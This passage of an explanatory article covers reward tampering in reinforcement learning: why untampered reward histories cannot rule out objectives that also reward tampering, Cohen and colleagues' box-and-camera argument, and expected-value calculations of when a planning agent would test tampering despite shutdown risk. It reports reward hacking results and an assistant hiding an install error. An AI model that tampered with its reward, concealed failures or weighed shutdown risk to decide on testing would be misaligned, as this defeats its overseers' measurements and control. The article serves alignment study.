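# Why observed rewards cannot rule out objectives that also reward tampering

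## What are reward, objective and tampering?

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent improperly influences the process that produces its own reward. It is a concern in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical scores, called rewards. Designers intend these scores to represent something they want, such as a clean office or a correct answer. But an agent that can interfere with the scoring process can also get a high score that way, possibly without cleaning the office or answering correctly.

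### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives information about the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is the charge of its battery, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when its battery is low, recharge. It earns a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

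What counts is the total, not the next reward. Over an episode of T steps, such as one working shift, the total is

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

and the learning algorithm looks for a policy that makes this sum as large as possible on average. Searching on a low battery may bring in a can now and a penalty of 3 soon afterwards, so a good policy sometimes gives up a can in order to recharge. Researchers call the whole arrangement of states, actions, chances of moving between states, and rewards a Markov decision process.

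The chapter also assumes that the reward is computed outside the agent, where the agent can't change it at will, because the reward defines the task. This assumption is harmless for a checkers program inside a simulator, but it may not hold for a machine working in the physical world. A reward "must be computed somewhere", as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out, perhaps in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could interfere with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes a simulation platform from the AI company DeepMind, calls the textbook's premise the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one. Tampering becomes possible when that assumption fails.

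### Intended, implemented and observed reward

Without secure feedback, the word "reward" covers several things that need separate names. The office-cleaning robot that Amodei and colleagues use as their running example illustrates this.

The *intended reward* is the reward the robot would get if someone scored its designers' purpose correctly. It would be high when the office is clean, including places where dirt is hard to see. Nobody can compute that directly, so the designers write a program, the *implemented reward function*, which might subtract one point for every mess in the camera image. This function can also be a model trained on people's ratings, and it can change as engineers patch it or new ratings come in. The *observed reward* is the number that actually reaches the robot, for instance −2 at 9:10. The *reward process* is everything that turns events in the office into that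 number: the camera, the code, any human raters and the channel that delivers the result.

The intended reward and the observed reward can be the same. If two coffee cups lie on the floor in plain view, the correct score is −2, the program computes −2, and the robot receives −2. If a third cup lies behind a door, where the camera can't see it, the intended reward drops to −3 but the observed reward stays at −2. If the robot has overwritten the program with one that returns 10 whatever the camera shows, the observed reward no longer depends on the cups at all.

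Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write the observed reward at time t as R(S_t; Θ_t) and the intended reward as R(S_t; Θ\*). Here S_t is the state, Θ_t is the reward function's setting at time t, and Θ\* is the setting the designers meant. The difficulty arises because Θ_t can change, including through the agent's own actions, while Θ\* stays fixed.

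In a toy world, a researcher can write down both the observed reward and a hidden reward that represents what the designers want, then compare them. Outside such worlds, nobody has the hidden reward to check against. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, made this comparison with language models that moved through small grids drawn in text. In one grid, a shortcut crosses a hazardous area. The observed reward penalizes the shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalizes it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one.

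### Gaming and tampering

*Reward hacking* is a general term for earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides it by what the agent exploits.

*Reward gaming* exploits a flaw in the reward function without altering the reward process. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The boat circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but still scored about 20 percent more than human players. The score counter worked as its programmers had written it. Çağatan and Zhao saw something similar in a grid version of a boat race, where GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one reward tile and back off. This is a less clear case of exploitation, because GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 in observed reward, while a Qwen model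 that completed the laps averaged 24.07.

*Reward function tampering* changes the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. The video game Super Mario World has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues conceded in 2018 that such examples were somewhat contrived and that careful software design might prevent them. An agent also tampers with the reward function when it stops its user from giving ratings or manipulates the user into giving better ones.

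*Input tampering* leaves the reward function intact but feeds it false information about the world. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving. The reward function works correctly, but it rewards the car for arriving because the position it receives is false.

Everitt and Hutter count input tampering as a form of reward tampering, but they also describe it as a special variety of gaming, because the agent fools a reward function that it has not altered. It differs from the example of the boat in the lagoon because the car has broken the normal relation between where it is and where the reward function places it, while the boat left that relation intact.

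These distinctions matter because the problems need different fixes. A better reward function would have stopped the boat from circling, but it does little against an agent that can replace the function, because the agent's reward then comes from the replacement, however good the original was. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest that tampering may require stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. Everitt and Hutter doubt that such protection can keep working as agents become more capable, so they look for designs that give the agent no reason to interfere.

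Older writing often uses the word "wireheading" for some or all of this. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food (Africa and Ting, 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*). Its meaning still varies. Amodei and colleagues apply it to an agent that physically replaces its objective function. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealized learning agents, applies it to control over the reward signal, the sensors or both. In that demonstration, one tile of a grid lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶, but a reader can't tell from the word "wireheading" alone whether the function or its input was altered.

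### Where the reward process begins

Calling something tampering requires judging what belongs to the reward process and which influences on it are improper. Neither judgment follows from the physical facts alone. Everitt and Hutter make this point formally. An ordinary Markov decision process has only states and actions, and nothing in it marks any of them as tampering. The label applies only after someone has interpreted part of the environment as the implemented reward function and specified how the agent may behave toward it.

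REALab makes this observable in a simulated world. Two blocks on the floor store the current reward as the distance between them along one axis, and there is no separate channel for reward. The agent can push these blocks like any other object, and a push that widens the gap raises the reward the agent reads. If the blocks did not store the reward, the same push would only move them.

"Improper" is no easier to define. A cleaning robot changes what its reward function receives when it turns its head, which it has to do to clean, and also when it glues a photograph of a spotless floor in front of its camera. Everitt and Hutter separate the two by asking whether the agent has pushed the relation between the world and the input outside its *intended* range, so the answer depends on what the designers intended. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for seeing no messes and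 so closes its eyes. The robot gamed a badly designed reward function if opening and closing the eyes is an ordinary action, but it tampered with the input if the designers meant open eyes to be part of how they measured cleanliness. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) has a related difficulty when it sorts cases of reward hacking into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments. The boundary between these categories is "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward signal and the environment together specify the task.

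The hardest cases involve people. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It might get the user dependent on addictive games, because a user with those tastes is easier to predict and please, and so would give higher ratings. This is tampering if the user's preferences count as part of the reward process, but it could be called good service if they count as part of the world the assistant is there to improve. Kumar and colleagues judge the assistant by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. That standard seems right, but it is still a choice, so whether an agent has tampered depends on what we decide to count as part of the reward process.

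### An objective that also pays for tampering

An *objective* assigns a value to each possible history, which is a complete sequence of actions and observations. The intended objective assigns the values the designers would. Once the designers have drawn the boundary, we can define a *tampering-extended objective*. It gives every history without tampering the same value as the intended objective does, but also gives high value to histories with tampering. For the cleaning robot, it might be "a clean office, or a scoring program that I have rewritten to return 10".

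If nobody touches the scoring program for a year, every number the robot receives that year fits both objectives, and another such year would not help tell them apart. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) describe the same ambiguity in terms of messages in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. People send an agent a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent has to work out what satisfied them, and it may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself. Cohen et al. argue that no observation can refute this conclusion. The next section sets out the formal reasoning.

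The tampering-extended objective fits the observed rewards even if the robot's scoring program is flawless and runs without interference every day, so the ambiguity does not come from poor reward design. Flaws like the one in the lagoon example would add a separate problem, because the rewards would then differ from the intended ones even without tampering.

Whether an agent has an incentive to tamper is a separate question from which objective the rewards are evidence for. It depends on what the agent is optimizing and what its actions can affect. An agent could consider the tampering-extended objective quite likely and still have nothing to gain from tampering, because none of its actions affects the reward process. An agent built simply to maximize observed reward has no uncertainty about its objective, and may gain a great deal by tampering.

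Africa and Ting prove a simple result about this kind of reward-maximizing agent. In their setup, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ below 1, so a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much. One action, always available, tampers with the measurement and yields a reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r < 1. Tampering forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. One step of honest work followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so tampering is better at every step, however patient the agent is. The advantage disappears only if honest work earns the maximum reward. The assumptions are strong, since a real attempt to tamper may fail or may prevent the agent from acting again.

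Agents also differ in what it means for them to have an objective. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and uses them to plan. As long as this agent assigns some probability to the tampering hypothesis, that hypothesis can affect which plan it ranks best.

A language model trained by reinforcement learning need not work like that. It is a neural network whose millions or billions of numerical weights determine its policy. In Africa and Ting's experiments, the model writes an answer, and the training algorithm compares the resulting reward with a running average and adjusts the weights to make outputs with above-average reward more probable. No step of this procedure involves forming hypotheses about what the reward means. When the researchers used the grade that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave its own work as its reward, it reached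 rewards of about 0.95 on a summarization task while the measured quality of its summaries stayed around 0.05. High grades became more frequent because they brought high reward, which did not require the model to plan to cheat.

In that experiment, the inflated grades occurred during training, and training reinforced them. If tampering never occurs in training, no weight update favors the intended objective over the tampering-extended one, or the reverse. The network's behavior at its first real opportunity to tamper then depends on how its learned behavior generalizes to a situation its rewards never covered.

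## Why do past rewards fit both the intended objective and one that also rewards tampering?

Bayes' rule shows why a record without tampering can't make either objective more probable relative to the other, however long it is.

### The derivation

Let R be the intended objective and R⁺ an extension of it that gives every history with tampering the highest possible value. Suppose an agent treats each objective as a hypothesis about its rewards. If R is right, the observed reward r_t is the amount step t added to the history's value under R, perhaps with some random error. If R⁺ is right, r_t is the amount added under R⁺ instead, with the same kind of error.

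Let h be the agent's record so far, made up of its actions, observations and rewards. The probability of h is the product of the probabilities of the action, observation and reward at each step, each given what came before. The agent chooses its actions based on what it has already seen, so the action probabilities are the same under both hypotheses. We assume for now that the probabilities of its observations apart from reward are also the same. Only the reward probabilities, P(r_t | past, R) and P(r_t | past, R⁺), can then differ.

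If h contains no tampering, neither does any earlier part of it. R and R⁺ then agree on the value of the history at every step, so they predict the same reward at every step, and P(h | R) = P(h | R⁺). Bayes' rule turns the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) into the odds after it (the posterior odds):

P(R⁺ | h) / P(R | h) = [P(R⁺) / P(R)] × [P(h | R⁺) / P(h | R)] = P(R⁺) / P(R)

The last fraction in the middle is 1, so the odds end where they began.

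Suppose the office-cleaning robot starts with a probability of 0.95 for R and 0.05 for R⁺. Its rewards are noisy, and the reward it receives in each episode has a probability of 0.8 under both R and R⁺. After ten episodes, the record of rewards has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, under both. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.102 and 0.0054, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.95 and 0.05 again. After a million episodes, the shared factor is much smaller, but it still cancels, so the probabilities remain 0.95 and 0.05.

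The robot can still learn a great deal else from the same record. For example, an objective that values clean desks and ignores the floor might give each episode's reward a probability of only 0.4. Each episode would then halve that objective's odds relative to R. The table compares R with one rival at a time, starting with a 95 percent probability for R.

| Rival objective | Probability of each reward under the rival | Rival at the start | After 10 episodes | After 1,000,000 episodes |
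|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean desks only | 0.4 | 5% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| Clean office, or tampering | 0.8 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Whether a planning agent would act on a 5 percent chance depends on further assumptions, such as how cheaply it can experiment.

The same ambiguity appeared in a design meant to prevent tampering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealized agent running on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator types in its rewards. The episode ends before the door opens. The agent considers a huge number of world-models, which are programs that predict its observations and rewards. The reward is the number the operator gives in some models and the number stored in the computer's memory in others. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both kinds of model can be equally accurate.

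The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* has a simpler version. A magic box shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and an agent reads the number through a camera. The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera captured.

Learners that don't use Bayes' rule can't distinguish the two objectives from past rewards either, though they may choose between them differently. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, suggest that neural networks have something loosely like a prior, because they tend to favor some weight settings over others. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions about practical agents from Bayesian results, because neural networks update imperfectly on new data.

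### Punishing examples of tampering

An obvious remedy is to add examples of tampering to the record and label them as wrong. For example, the designers could show the camera a high number written on paper and give the agent no reward for it.

This does rule out some objectives. Suppose there are three ways to tamper: covering the camera with a photograph, rewriting the scoring program, and pressuring the person who gives ratings. An objective can reward any combination of these, which makes seven tampering-extended objectives, and we split the 0.05 equally among them. The designers then stage the photograph trick repeatedly and keep the reward low each time. This rules out the four objectives that reward the photograph trick. The other three fit the low rewards as well as R does. After rescaling, their combined probability is about 0.022, and repeating the photograph trick will never lower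 it.

The designers could also punish rewriting and pressure, but they can punish only the acts of tampering that somebody knows about. An objective that rewards tampering only when nobody flags it therefore fits all the labeled examples.

In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives the example of a button that operators press to tell the agent that a reward doesn't count. The agent's hypothesis can then become "my reward is the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits every labeled example. Secret tests can rule out some objectives that reward tampering, but not all of them. If the designers stage tampering that appears to go unnoticed and punish it afterwards, they refute objectives that reward tampering whenever it appears unnoticed, but not those that reward it when nobody ever punishes it.

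Labeled examples might still help indirectly by adding exceptions to the tampering hypothesis, each of which makes it longer to state. Cohen thinks it may be possible to make the hypothesis so complicated that an agent would not consider it, but he leaves open whether that is a reasonable approach. It would rely on the agent's preference for simple hypotheses, because the tampering hypothesis would still fit every reward.

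### What could tell them apart

An untampered record doesn't change the odds between R and R⁺, so a strong enough prior could be enough to choose between them. A common prior in theoretical work halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. If R⁺ took 20 more bits than R, it would start out about a million times less probable and stay that way.

For a chess program, Cohen considers "I get reward for winning" much simpler than a hypothesis that includes planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and ways to make that computer record a win. But an agent that works with computers and cameras has to model them anyway, so the tampering hypothesis adds little complexity. It could even be simpler than the intended one, because "the number in this memory cell" may be easier to specify than "a clean office, as the designers understand it".

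Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed their agent's prior to favor harmless world-models. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a factor β, below 1, for each cell of memory the model uses during an episode. A model in which the agent's actions affect its current rewards through the outside world must represent that world as well as the room, which should take more memory. Assuming that it does, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

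The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, and the evidence for that assumption is indirect. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment. The agent is also purely theoretical, because it would have to simulate the entire world.

The robot might also learn from information other than reward, which the derivation excluded by assumption. Suppose the designers lock the server room and leave a note asking the robot not to edit the scoring program. They are more likely to do this if they want a clean office than if they would be just as happy with an edited program. If they are ten times as likely, the odds in favor of the intended objective rise from 19 to 1 to 190 to 1, and the probability of the tampering-extended objective falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. However, this only helps an agent that is trying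 to work out what the designers want. An agent that only wants to predict its reward needs to know what number it would receive if it edited the program anyway, and the note is little evidence of that.

### What an act of tampering proves

R and R⁺ predict different rewards once an agent tampers. Suppose the robot rewrites its scoring program and receives a reward of 10. Under R, a reward that high in a dirty office had a probability of, say, 0.001. Under R⁺ it had a probability of 0.8. The odds move from 19 to 1 in favor of R to about 42 to 1 against it, a shift that a million ordinary episodes could not produce. In the example with the box, the agent slips a piece of paper between the box and the camera and gets the reward written on the paper. As The Conversation puts it, it is then no longer true that "past rewards match the number on the box".

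But the designers still want a clean office. The robot has disproved the claim that R predicts its rewards, but it has gained no evidence that the designers meant something other than R. In Everitt and Hutter's 2019 notation, the robot changed Θ_t, the current setting of its reward function, but not Θ\*, the setting the designers intended.

If the attempt fails and the reward stays low, this is evidence against R⁺, at least for that kind of tampering. Observations can therefore refute particular versions of the tampering reading, as the staged photographs did, but not all of them, because some version always rewards only tampering that hasn't been tried yet. This qualifies the argument by Cohen and colleagues that no observation can refute the tampering reading.

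An agent that takes reward as evidence about a purpose, and not as the purpose itself, could in principle conclude that the 10 is wrong. To do that, it needs some idea of when rewards are trustworthy, which it can't get from the rewards alone.

### When any reward might be corrupt

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out how badly an agent can do without such an idea. They add a corruption function C to an ordinary Markov decision process. In each state s, it turns the intended reward into the observed one:

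observed reward in s = C_s(intended reward in s)

In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, the corruption function C turns every intended reward into 1. In states where the sensor works, C leaves the reward unchanged. The agent doesn't know the intended rewards or C, only which combinations of the two are possible.

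Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less intended reward a policy earns than the best policy for someone who knows the true situation. A policy's worst-case regret is its regret in whichever possible world is worst for it. Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then, for any policy,

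worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the worst-case regret of the worst policy

Suppose the robot has 100 steps to spend showering or baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 per step for either. In one world, baking is worth 1 per step, showering is worth 0, and the shower's sensor is broken. In another, the values are reversed and the kitchen's sensor is broken. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it always showers, its regret is 100 in the first world and 0 in the second. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 50 in each. No policy can have a regret below 50 in both worlds, and the worst possible regret is 100.

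In the general proof, every world has such a mirror world. Each intended reward x becomes 1 − x in the mirror world, and the new corruption function turns 1 − x back into x before applying the original corruption. All observed rewards are therefore the same in both worlds, so any policy behaves identically in both.

If the policy earns G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. If M and m are the highest and lowest totals any policy could earn in the original world, its regret is M − G there and G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least (M − m)/2. The bound follows from choosing the world where M − m is largest.

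*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar result that does not involve corruption. If the true reward function could be any of a rich enough set, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. For example, if a world has two states and the reward could be for being in either one, an agent can do no better than alternate between them.

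The theorem about corrupt rewards relies on the same idea as the derivation for R and R⁺, because in both cases two hypotheses give the same record the same probability. It is stronger in one respect, since the mirror worlds remain indistinguishable even after the agent has visited every state, whereas R and R⁺ can be distinguished the first time the agent tampers. But this strength comes from allowing every conceivable kind of corruption, so observed rewards need not be connected to intended ones. Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising. It shows that an agent needs some assumption about its reward process but gives no reason to expect any particular kind of corruption.

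The paper therefore tests two restrictions. The first limits corruption by assuming that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. The second makes the environment easy by assuming that the agent can travel between any two states, that it can stay in any state, and that high rewards are common.

Even if few states can be corrupt, the observed rewards may fit several combinations of intended rewards. Suppose there are two states, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. The agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Of the four possible combinations of intended rewards, it can rule out only 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, because then both observations would be wrong. If the agent could also get a report on each state while in the other one, and these reports matched its observations, it could conclude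 that the observed rewards are the intended ones. This is called decoupled feedback.

Even with both restrictions in place, two natural agents can fail almost completely. One maximizes expected observed reward, and the other maximizes expected intended reward, using the observed reward only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds in which the worst-case regret of both agents averages 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, the average regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

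The agent that uses reward as evidence also fails. After exploring, it settles on the state that seems most likely to have a high intended reward. In some other world in the set, that state is nearly worthless, but the agent would observe exactly the same rewards, so it cannot tell which world it is in.

Randomness helps if few states are corrupt. A "quantilizing" agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, so it is unlikely to choose a corrupt one. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt in an easy environment, the agent's average regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

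Everitt and colleagues also tried this in a small grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged 0.924 in observed reward but only 0.009 in intended reward, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. A quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.915 in observed reward and 0.765 in intended reward, though its results varied widely between runs.

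These results represent a hijacked reward channel as a set of states with false rewards. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent can change the corruption function itself, as when it rewrites its scoring program.

### What other data can identify

Data that fit several objectives are a familiar problem in reward learning, where researchers infer a reward function from people's behavior or judgments. A reward function is *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data would leave more than one candidate. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which candidates remain for various kinds of data.

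A learner that sees the exact total discounted reward of every possible episode still can't tell how the reward is spread over the steps. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′ leaves every total the same, because the additions cancel over the whole episode. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that is zero at the start and end of an episode. The learner also can't tell what the reward would be for moves that no episode could contain.

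Neither gap matters as long as the environment stays the same, because the additions don't change which policy is best and the agent can never make the impossible moves. Ambiguity does harm only when the remaining candidates lead to different actions. R and R⁺ do so whenever tampering is possible and yields more reward than honest work. A record without tampering is also much less complete than the data in this theorem, which would include episodes with tampering if the agent could tamper.

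People's behavior can be a weaker source of evidence. Psychological research suggests that people discount a reward t steps away by a factor like 1/(1 + kt), which makes their preferences change over time. Such a person might buy a gym membership intending to exercise, then go home instead. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that watching people who discount like this is generally not enough to identify even the best policy for them.

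Comparisons between episodes could separate R from R⁺, but only if they included episodes with tampering and the person comparing them could see the tampering. In a common model, the person prefers the better of two episodes with a probability that depends on the difference in value. Anyone who knew all these probabilities could work out the value of every episode up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

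Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when people see only part of an episode. In their example, an AI assistant tries to install software, fails, and hides the error message. The user sees a log without errors and can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or left the system untouched. Lang and colleagues assume that the learner knows exactly what the person would believe after each observation. Even then, the person's comparisons sometimes identify their values up to a constant, but sometimes leave so much undetermined that the learned objective could lead to arbitrarily high regret.

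Ambiguity that is harmless in training can also become harmful if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues consider actions whose possible results differ between training and deployment. They prove that for any intended reward function, there is another that gives every action the same long-term value in training but can give these actions any expected reward in deployment. The proof requires that reward can depend on the state an action leads to. For example, a robot might train with a locked scoring program and then work with an unlocked one. Its attempts to edit the program fail in training but succeed in deployment, and the training rewards don't determine how much reward its learned objective assigns to a rewritten program.

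## When would a planning agent act on the tampering reading?

An agent that assigns a 5 percent probability to an objective that rewards tampering can ignore that possibility or test it with an experiment. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced planning agent would run the experiment, discover that tampering increases its reward, and keep tampering. They also argue that such an agent would seize the world's resources to protect its reward, but that conclusion needs further assumptions, and the case for it is weaker.

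### The box and the camera

The argument starts from the magic box, which displays a number for how good the world is. The number is always right, so the designers have no trouble measuring what they care about. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect this reward.

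In the *distal model*, reward is the number the box shows. In a *proximal model*, reward is a number closer to the agent's own computation, such as the one the camera sees or the one that travels down the wire after the program has read the digits. The distal model corresponds to the intended objective, and the proximal models are versions of the tampering-extended one, so ordinary rewards never change the odds between the distal model and a proximal one.

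The agent can test the two models by slipping a piece of paper between the box and the camera. If the paper has a 1 on it and the box shows 0.6, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts a reward of 1. The agent receives 1 and drops the distal model. The plan with the highest predicted reward is then to keep a 1 in front of the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news article about the research, describes a version in which the agent earns reward when its camera detects a smile. There, the agent runs the test by gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera.

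Anyone who knows how the camera is connected can predict that the experiment will favor the proximal model, however improbable the agent thought it was. The 5 percent probability the agent initially gave that model therefore affects only whether it runs the experiment.

The argument also applies without the box. *Environmental goals*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes an agent that should earn reward only by putting a real apricot on a plate. A sufficiently capable agent would have other ways to produce the same input as a real apricot would.

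### Six assumptions

Cohen, the paper's lead author, restates and defends each of its six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do. People have thought of the proximal model, so the agent will too.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally. It will therefore run an experiment that is worth its cost.
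3. An advanced agent probably has no large built-in bias against the proximal model. This keeps the model probable enough to be worth testing.
4. An experiment to separate the models costs little according to both of them. This makes the test a good bet even for an agent that expects the distal model to win.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably manage it. This supports the claim that some plan would give the agent lasting control over its reward.
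6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. This supports the claim that people would fail to stop it.

Under Assumptions 1 to 4, an agent that can tamper will test the proximal model and then tamper. The larger conclusion about resources also needs Assumptions 5 and 6. The argument further requires the agent to plan far ahead and keep seeing its rewards. Cohen concedes in the essay that the paper could have stated more clearly that a test must be possible. He covers the case where it isn't by treating an impossible test as infinitely expensive.

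Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays many unfamiliar video games, each 50 times. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns points. An agent that is good at this already forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, and he expects it to do the same in other settings. Other researchers dispute that a network trained by reward would pursue reward at all.

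He is less sure that every advanced agent will plan rationally about what to learn, because he has designed a theoretical agent that doesn't. He expects ordinary progress to produce agents that plan this way unless someone deliberately builds them differently. In the essay, he gives a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who ignore the argument would violate at least one of its assumptions. He calls his figures deliberately optimistic, but they are personal estimates that he has no data to check.

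### What a test is worth

Suppose honest work pays 0.6 a step. Tampering pays 1 a step if the tampering reading is right, which has a probability of 0.05, and pays 0 otherwise. One step of tampering settles the question. With n steps remaining, the agent's expected totals are

never testing: 0.6n

testing now: 0.05 × n + 0.95 × 0.6 × (n − 1)

If the tampering reading is right, the agent earns 1 on every step, including the test. If it is wrong, the agent loses one step and then returns to honest work. The difference between the totals is

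0.02n − 0.57

The test lowers the expected total reward by 0.57 but adds 0.02 for each remaining step, so it is worthwhile when at least 29 steps remain. With 1,000 steps remaining, testing raises the expected total from 600 to about 619.

More generally, let p be the probability of the tampering reading and r the pay for honest work. Testing then pays when

n > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The table changes one feature of the example at a time. In the rows about shutdown, the risk comes right after the test and is the same under both readings, and later tampering adds no risk.

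| Case | Steps that must remain |
|---|---|
| Original example | 29 |
| Tampering reading has a probability of 1% | 149 |
| Tampering reading has a probability of 0.1% | 1,499 |
| Honest work pays 0.9 a step | 172 |
| Testing brings a fine of 6 points | 329 |
| Testing brings a 1% chance of permanent shutdown | 41 |
| Testing brings a 3% chance of permanent shutdown | 394 |
| Testing brings a 4% chance of permanent shutdown | No number is enough |

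A longer horizon can make testing worthwhile despite a small prior or a fixed fine, but not despite a substantial risk of shutdown. Over a long future, testing raises the average reward per step from 0.6 to 0.62, or about 3 percent. The agent loses all future reward if it is shut down, so a risk above roughly 3 percent outweighs the gain no matter how many steps remain.

An agent that discounts future rewards has a limited horizon even if it runs forever. In the original example, testing is worthwhile if the discount factor is above about 0.965, and a more short-sighted agent would not test.

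These figures assume that the agent must stop working while it tests, but in the box-and-paper example it might be able to do both. If the box still shows 0.6 while the agent holds up the paper, the distal model predicts 0.6 during the test and the expected reward is 0.62. Testing is then worthwhile even with one step left, for any probability of the tampering reading above zero. Cohen discusses this kind of experiment, which gives up little reward, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that an agent with a long horizon would probably try tampering "just in case", even if it found the intended reading quite a bit more plausible.

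### Can a strong enough prior prevent the test?

Cohen accepts that the argument fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards, because the proximal model is then far more complex than the distal one. Such an agent would also struggle to test which model is right. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says it would have to use its pawn moves to send some kind of message to the people watching.

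The bias toward the distal model doesn't have to be enormous to rule out testing. If the prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, and the proximal model takes b more bits than the distal one, the agent in the example tests only if more than 1.5 × 2ᵇ steps remain. Each extra bit therefore doubles the horizon required. At ten steps a second, a difference of 20 bits rules out testing for horizons of up to about two days, 28 bits for up to about 15 months, and 38 bits for up to about 1,300 years.

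However, the bias only helps if the agent would lose some reward by testing. If it can hold up the paper without interrupting its work, even a difference of 38 bits leaves a tiny expected gain from testing and no loss to outweigh it.

Designers could try to create such a bias on purpose by using labeled examples of tampering to add exceptions to the proximal model. But they would have to do this for every proximal model, including those about the wire and the computer's memory, because the agent needs only one worth testing.

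Cohen gives three reasons to think that advanced agents won't have a large bias of this kind. First, much valuable work, unlike chess, involves the physical world, where the proximal model adds little complexity. People can sometimes keep the physical world out of a task by picking out a small, self-contained problem, as they did with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Second, he expects advanced agents to become better than people at finding such problems, so operators with real-world goals would have little reason to confine an agent to one. Third, he expects developers to build agents on ready-made world models, which would already describe computers and sensors.

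His remaining reason is that an agent that dismisses the proximal model without evidence would probably dismiss other reasonable hypotheses too, which would make it less competent. That seems right if the agent is generally reluctant to consider new ideas, but less so if its bias is narrow. An agent could be open-minded about chemistry, markets and people while holding a fixed view of where its reward comes from. Building that bias is difficult, but the argument from competence doesn't show that it's impossible.

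### Experiments that are costly or irreversible

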